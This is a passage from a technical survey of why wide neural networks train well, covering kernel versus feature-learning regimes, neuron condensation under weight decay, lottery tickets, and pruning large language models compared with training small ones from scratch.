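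*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) proves this contrast for deep fully connected networks. The theorem covers every way of scaling the initial weights and learning rate as powers of the width. If training is stable and changes the function at all, the infinitely wide network either learns features or follows the kernel equations, but not both. Learning features here means that the outputs of the last hidden layer change by an amount that doesn't vanish as the width grows. The default scaling in common software leads to the kernel regime, because its largest stable learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width.

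Their alternative, the maximal update parametrization or μP, changes every layer as much as possible without making training unstable. It starts the output weights at about 1/n instead of the default 1/√n, so in a network of width 1,000 they start at about 0.001 instead of 0.032. It also uses a learning rate proportional to n for the input layer, constant for the hidden layers and proportional to 1/n for the output layer.

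Yang and Hu computed the infinitely wide limits exactly for two tasks that depend on learned features. One was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. These lists stayed essentially random in the kernel limit, but in the μP limit those for American cities and states separated into groups. The μP limit also outperformed ordinary finite networks, which approached its performance as they became wider.

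The two extremes are sharply divided only at infinite width, and a real network can be anywhere between them. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes this range with a single number r, which runs from 0 in the kernel regime to ½ in μP. In a hidden layer of width n, an update changes the output by about nʳ, while the output has a length of about √n. At width 10,000, the relative change is about 1% for r = 0, 10% for r = ¼, and 100% for r = ½. Karkada's derivation is informal and uses a three-layer linear network, but a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved as predicted.

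A network can learn features without its neurons condensing. In 2021, Tao Luo and colleagues worked out how the training of two-layer ReLU networks depends on the scale of their initial weights as the width m goes to infinity. When both layers start at similar scales, the behaviour depends on the size of each neuron's initial contribution to the output. If that contribution is well above 1/m, such as 1/√m, the incoming weights barely change. If it is well below 1/m, such as 1/m², they move many times their starting length, and experiments find that the neurons condense. The two-layer version of μP is on the border, at 1/m. Its neurons turn by an amount that does not shrink to zero as m grows, but they can remain spread over many directions.

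### Fitting first and condensing later

A network can also pass from one regime to the other during a single run if it trains with weight decay for long enough. Xu, Lin and colleagues trained 200 ReLU neurons on four points from a curve made of two ReLU pieces. The starting weights were about 0.12, so each neuron contributed about 0.014, nearly three times the border value of 1/200. They ran 80,000 full-batch steps with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001, and divided training into three stages.

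In the fitting stage, the network learned the four points within a few hundred steps, and the training loss reached its lowest value at step 447. The neurons still pointed in widely scattered directions, as in the kernel regime. The function matched the points but not the curve between them.

During the compression stage, which lasted until about step 16,000, weight decay shrank the neurons' contributions aᵢ|wᵢ| until they levelled off. It also kept the network from fitting the points perfectly, and the small remaining error grew as the weights shrank. For a single example, this error is a fraction λ/(K + λ) of the target, where λ is the weight decay and K is the squared length of the output's gradient. With λ = 0.001, it is 0.1% at K = 1 and 1% at K = 0.1. The error pulls neurons towards the directions that would reduce it most, and a larger error pulls harder. With n training examples,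 the pull peaks or troughs in at most 4n directions, so at most 16 for the four examples here.

In the condensation stage, the contributions hardly changed, but the neurons turned towards the nearest attracting direction and the spread within each group shrank exponentially. For balanced neurons close to such a direction, the equations imply that the spread falls by a factor of e about every 10,000 steps, or by a factor of about 600 between steps 16,000 and 80,000. Weight decay also helps balance the neurons by making a² − |w|² decay towards zero.

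By the end, the active neurons had formed two main groups and a weak third one whose output was nearly constant. The test loss, which measures the fit at inputs between the four points, fell long after the training loss reached its minimum, a delay like that in grokking. Neurons that were inactive on all four points kept their scattered directions, but weight decay alone would shrink their contributions to about a ten-millionth of the starting value.

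Two comparison runs used no weight decay. With the same starting weights, the network fitted the points just as quickly but never condensed. With much smaller starting weights, it condensed into two main groups but took longer to fit the points, and some weak neurons remained scattered.

The proof that groups contract assumes exactly balanced neurons and a slowly moving attracting direction. It does not show that the final directions are those of the target curve. On three other curves, the neurons condensed into more directions than the target needed.

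### Networks of practical size

The conditions that push a layer towards one regime or the other are fairly clear for small networks:

| Condition | Neurons keep their starting directions | Neurons turn and gather into groups |
|---|---|---|
| Starting contribution of each of m neurons | well above 1/m | well below 1/m |
| Learning rate | small | large |
| Regularization | none | weight decay or dropout |
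| Width | large, with the usual scaling | moderate, or large with smaller starting weights |

The evidence is weakest for the learning rate. Yang and Hu cite a simple model in which a large learning rate moves a network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows only logarithmically with width. The balance between layers also matters. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reports that deep linear networks learn the strongest features first when their layers start at matching scales, and learn all features at similar speeds when the scales are very different.

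Ordinary networks of moderate width are probably closer to feature learning than the limit theorems suggest. Karkada found that a convolutional network with default scaling trained stably at moderate widths and learning rates, and became unstable only at large width with a high learning rate. But a network can move away from its starting weights without its neurons condensing into groups. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Xu, Zhang and Zhou saw clear groups of similar filters in the last convolutional layer and much weaker ones in the first. They describe condensation as a tendency that training choices can strengthen or suppress, and warn that merging neurons in a partly condensed layer can reduce accuracy.

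For transformers, the theory covers only very simple cases. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed a one-layer transformer with tiny starting weights. At first the attention scores are almost equal, so the model averages its inputs, and the query and key weights hardly affect the loss. The value weights, which determine what each token passes on, grow first and align along a single direction. Once the value weights have settled, the query and key matrices start to train and collapse towards low rank. The proofs assume conditions on the state of training that Chen and Luo checked in experiments but did not derive.

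Xu, Lin and colleagues tested weight decay on a two-layer transformer that learned to apply two simple additions or subtractions in a row. They trained it on 14 of the 16 possible pairs of operations. With a weight decay of 0.8, the rows of the query and key matrices aligned, and the model was much more accurate on the two missing pairs than without weight decay. The test compares only one run with weight decay and one without, and 0.8 is 80 times the usual default for AdamW.

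In the largest experiment, reported in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens. They compared the standard scale for initial weights, 1/√d for a matrix with d inputs, with a scale of 1/d. For d = 2,048, these scales are about 0.022 and 0.0005. They tracked each matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 has a stable rank of 1.3.

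At the standard scale, the models did not go through a condensed phase. The stable rank started high and declined slowly, and the rows of the matrices did not form groups. At the smaller scale, the rows aligned into a few blocks early in training and the stable rank dropped steeply, but it rose again as the matrices developed more directions. These models therefore acted as narrower ones only for a time.

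The smaller scale also gave better models, but at first the advantage shrank with size, from a 0.05 reduction in loss for the smallest model to 0.003 for the largest. Part of the reason was that the models' normalisation layers add a constant of 10⁻⁵ to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant dominated the much smaller signals. Small starting weights also made attention concentrate more on the first token. After Hang and colleagues reduced the constant and added gates to the attention heads, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 25.0% on eight benchmarks with the smaller scale and 22.5% with the standard one. They estimate that the improvement in loss was equivalent to having 79% more parameters.

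They attribute the gains to condensation, which would make the model fit simple explanations before complicated ones, but their experiments don't isolate that cause. AdamW's steps are roughly the same size whatever the size of the weights, so smaller starting weights also change faster relative to their size. A model could benefit from this even if its neurons never formed groups.

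## Why not train the small network from the start?

A trained network can often lose most of its weights and keep its accuracy, so a small network can be as accurate as a large one. But training the small network from random weights usually gives a worse result. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights removed. The network classified 74.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly when a method called AC/DC removed the weights during training, but only 70.6% when they kept the same connections and trained again from random weights.

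Extra parameters might help training find a solution, put a solution closer to the random initial weights, or increase the share of possible weight settings that compute simple functions.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, asked whether the surviving connections could have learned the task alone. They trained a network, removed the 20% of its weights with the smallest magnitude, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated the cycle on what remained. A weight that went from 0.3 to 1.2 would return to 0.3, while one that went from 0.5 to 0.01 would be set to zero permanently. Fifteen rounds leave about 3.5% of the weights.

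Frankle and Carbin trained a network with 266,000 weights to classify handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network, and with 3.6% left it was still as accurate as the full network. When they gave the remaining connections new random starting values, accuracy began to fall once only 21% of the weights were left. They called the successful subnetworks winning tickets, because the original starting values happened to suit training. They also conjectured, without testing it, that SGD finds and trains such a subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates.

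The method failed on larger networks at ordinary learning rates. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned a ResNet-50 and reset the surviving weights to their starting values. The resulting subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.4% from new random weights and 76.1% for the full network. When they instead reset the surviving weights to their values after five passes through the data, about 5.5% of the way through training, the subnetwork matched the full network.

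To explain the difference, they trained two copies of each subnetwork on the same data in different random orders, then measured the error along the straight line between the two results. At these extreme levels of pruning, subnetworks matched the full network only if the error stayed low along the whole line. The larger networks reached this point after a few passes of ordinary training.

How far a network can shrink before it needs special starting weights depends on how oversized it was. A ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 could lose up to 20% of its weights at random without harm. With between 80% and 13.4% of its weights remaining, only subnetworks from the train-and-prune procedure worked, and below 13.4% none did. For the much larger VGG-16, the two limits were 16.8% and 1.2% of weights remaining.

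Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, argue from their experiments that retrained tickets end up in the same regions of parameter space as the full network, and that iterative magnitude pruning can't find them without training the full network first. Like the lottery subspaces of Larsen and colleagues, a ticket contains information from an earlier training run.

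### What the full network contributes

Much of that information is in the signs of the weights. Gadhikar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only the connections AC/DC had kept. Starting from AC/DC's final signs and random sizes, it reached 74.9% accuracy, matching the original. With the final sizes and random signs instead, it reached only 70.9%. In a network of 25 million weights, recording which 10% survive takes about 1.5 MB and their signs another 0.3 MB, compared with 100 MB for all the weights at 32 bits each.

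Choosing which connections to keep can even replace training the weights. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes earlier work that took a wide ResNet-50 with random weights and found a subnetwork in it that was as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34. Finding that subnetwork still required a search guided by the data.

A single neuron shows why signs are hard to learn in a small network. Suppose we train a·ReLU(w·x) to match ReLU(x). Training works only if both weights start positive. If it starts at a = 0.5, w = −0.5, the neuron is active only for negative inputs, where the correct output is 0, so small gradient steps shrink both weights towards zero. The gradient vanishes when both weights are zero, so w never becomes positive. Starting at a = −0.5, w = 0.5 also fails, because the output has the wrong sign and both weights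 again shrink towards zero.

A second, irrelevant input with its own weight can help training recover from a start with negative w and positive a. With this input, the neuron is active for some positive values of x as well, and the errors on those examples can push w through zero. Once w is positive, the second weight can be removed. The extra input can't change the sign of a, but Gadhikar and colleagues showed that writing each weight as a product of two numbers can help training recover from a start with negative a and positive w. They also proved that no smooth rewriting of w and a can fix a negative w without the extra input. On ImageNet, their method raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with a random 10% of its connections from 71.6% to 72.2%, still well below AC/DC.

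AC/DC alternates between training all the weights and training only the largest ones. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) found that weights received unusually large gradients when they were restored after being removed, and that many late sign changes happened in the phases that trained all the weights. On CIFAR-100, shortening those phases from ten passes through the data to three hardly changed accuracy.

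They then replaced most of these phases with one that needs less arithmetic. It trains the current connections plus a small share of the removed ones, chosen for their large gradients. For a ResNet-50 with 95% of its weights removed, this reached 73.1% on ImageNet, the same as AC/DC, with 24% of the arithmetic of ordinary training, compared with 53% for AC/DC. RigL, which keeps the network sparse throughout and swaps connections as it trains, reached 69.7% with 13% of the arithmetic. These reductions are theoretical, because the software still stored full matrices. The new method also begins with a period of training all the weights.

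In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, 80% of them zero by the end of training, the new method reached a perplexity of 21.3, compared with 23.0 for AC/DC and 23.1 for RigL, in one run each. The extra weights therefore seem useful mainly as candidates for the final network, and training can do without most of them most of the time. Fine-tuning needs even less searching. According to *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), training a random subset of a pretrained language model's parameters is enough for reinforcement learning if the subset is sufficiently large.

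### Does a small final layer imply a small network?

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025) argue in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* that networks need their width to search for a solution but not to represent it. They fine-tuned three networks, froze them, and used a fixed random matrix to project the features entering the final classifier into far fewer dimensions. They then trained a new linear classifier on the projected features.

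| Network and task | Classes | Features | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2,048 → 128 | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-100 | 100 | 768 → 64 | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| BERT, MNLI (sentence pairs) | 3 | 768 → 64 | 83.7% | 83.6% |

The abstract reports compression of up to 16 times at a loss of around 1%, but only ResNet-50 reached 16 times, and it lost 2.2 points. With 128 PCA directions instead of random ones, ResNet-50 lost 1.2 points.

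The test's design partly guarantees good results. A linear classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so only differences between scores matter. Three classes have two independent differences, so BERT's classifier uses at most two directions in its 768-dimensional feature space. With 100 classes, the limit is 99. Beyond this, the experiment shows that random directions work nearly as well as well-chosen ones.

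The result covers only the last layer, so it doesn't support a claim about the rest of the network. Shrinking ResNet-50's classifier from 204,800 weights to 12,800 removes less than 1% of the network's weights. Applying the random matrix adds 262,144 multiplications, so the compressed version needs more arithmetic than the original. Every layer that computes the 2,048 features keeps its full width. Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov acknowledge this limitation and say that earlier layers may have to stay wide. They propose training a small network to produce the compressed features directly, but leave that test to future work.

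### A nearer solution

Extra parameters can also help without a search among subnetworks. In MNIST experiments by Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, extra parameters mostly enlarged the set of solutions, and a larger set tends to pass closer to a random starting point. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n weights and has to rise by 2. The nearest solution changes each weight by 2/n, so its distance from the starting point is 2/√n, which is 2 for one weight and 0.2 for 100 weights.

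The same arithmetic applies when there are more conditions to meet. If the solutions formed a flat subspace through the origin, defined by 750 conditions, a random starting point for a network with 199,210 weights would typically be about 6% of its own length away from that subspace, compared with 61% for a network with 2,000 weights. Real solution sets curve, so these figures are only illustrations. Extra dimensions can also open a way around an obstacle, as the second input did for the single neuron.

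This account fits the finding that moderately smaller networks train well from any random start. It fits Shoaib and Li's materials networks less well, because the wider networks needed more random directions. Frankle and Carbin also found that the weights of winning tickets moved further during training than other weights, which counts against the idea that tickets start close to their final values.

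Evidence from very small networks suggests the opposite. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) measures the share of patterns in a trained sparse network that were already present, with at most one mismatch, before sparse training began. This share was 69.3% for a ticket reset to its starting weights, 78.9% for a ticket reset to an early point in training, and 54.6% for a random sparse network. A ticket could start with nearly the right pattern and still need large changes in the sizes of its weights.

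### Simple functions take up more room

Starting close to a solution explains why a large network fits its training data easily, but not why it does well on new data. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that if a narrow network could have produced the labels, most parameter settings of a wide network that fit enough training data also do well on new examples.

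Their smallest example is a program written as 100 random bits, which a computer reads only as far as the first marker that means "END". A particular 10-bit program, including the marker, leaves the other 90 bits free, so one string in 1,024 runs it. Only about one string in a billion runs a particular 30-bit program. All strings are equally likely, but a particular short program is far more likely to appear than a particular long one. If every string had to stop at its marker, each program would appear once and this preference would vanish.

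Unused neurons in a wide network are like the unread bits. When a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without changing the function the network computes.

The proof concerns a learning method called guess and check, which draws random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the right function, ε the error rate to allow, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of training examples N is sufficient if

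N > (−log p + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

For the 10-bit program, with ε = 10% and δ = 5%, about 180 examples are enough, whether the strings have 100 bits or a million. A standard bound that counts every string gives about 720 examples for 100 bits and 6.9 million for a million bits. The new bound is smaller because guess and check will probably reach the right function after about 1/p draws, so the examples only have to rule out the wrong functions drawn before then. Each example has more than a 10% chance of ruling out a function with an error rate above 10%.

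For neural networks, the main theorem assumes yes-or-no labels without mistakes, and a "teacher" network of the same depth that reproduces them all. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability, and the nonlinearity must output zero at zero. If the wide network's layers have widths d_l and the teacher's have widths d*_l, then

−log p ≤ log Q · Σ_l (d*_l · d_{l−1} + d*_l)

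A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and one output has 643,501 parameters, including biases. For a teacher with 20 neurons in each hidden layer, and 16,141 parameters in total, the bound is 26,221. If each hidden neuron also has its own scaling factor, setting that factor to zero switches the neuron off, and a second version of the bound gives 18,102.

The wide network therefore needs only slightly more examples than the narrow one would. The theorem explains why extra width need not harm generalization, but it can't explain why a narrow network does worse when trained alone. Buzaglo and colleagues note that ordinary training may be unable to find a narrow solution even if one exists, which fits the search explanation.

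It is also unclear whether narrow teachers exist for realistic tasks. For the bound to match ResNet-50's error on ImageNet, the teacher could have only about 159,000 parameters. The SqueezeNet that Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained has nearly eight times as many and reached 55.5% accuracy, though other weights for the same network might do better. A version of the theorem for continuous weights covers two-layer networks and requires the examples to lie at least a minimum distance from the boundaries where neurons switch on or off. On random Gaussian data, this distance was so small that the resulting bound was no better than the first.

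Finally, guess and check is different from gradient descent. In earlier experiments by Chiang and colleagues, it generalized as well as SGD, but it is too slow for more than a few dozen examples. However, the theorem implies that the share of solutions that generalize badly shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows. SGD would therefore reach them often only if it were biased towards them, and whether it ever is remains an open question.

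### When compressing beats training small

In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared pruning a large network with training a small one from the start. They trained a language model with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 design on 200 billion tokens, removed half its parameters with various pruning methods, and trained each resulting network on another 50 billion tokens. They also trained networks of the same small designs from random weights, on either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

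| What pruning removed (method) | Random start, 50 billion | Pruned, then 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Channels (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Two weights in every four (SparseGPT) | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Any weights (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |
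| Any weights (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |

With 50 billion tokens each, the pruned model always outperformed the small network trained from the start, by 4 to 9 points. With equal total tokens, the two were within two points of each other, and neither was consistently better. Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps an advantage only when it removes individual weights, though FLAP, which removes whole channels, also outperformed training from the start. The advantage shrank as they pruned more and disappeared at about 81%.

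The large model uses more compute per token than the small one, so training it and then pruning it takes more compute than training the small model on the same number of tokens. If compute per token is proportional to parameter count, training the large model and then the pruned one takes about 60% more compute than training a model of 4.5 billion parameters on all 250 billion tokens. With the two Minitron methods, training the large model and pruning it also gave a worse model. When pruning removes scattered weights, the two routes take about the same compute, because ordinary hardware gains little speed from the zeros.

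The comparison changes if the large model already exists. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a pruned and retrained model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed models of the same size trained from scratch, with much less training computation. This excludes the computation used to train the large original, on the grounds that developers need a strong large model anyway. A developer who has one can get a good half-size model with little more computation, but someone who needs only the small model can do about as well by using all the computation to train it from scratch.
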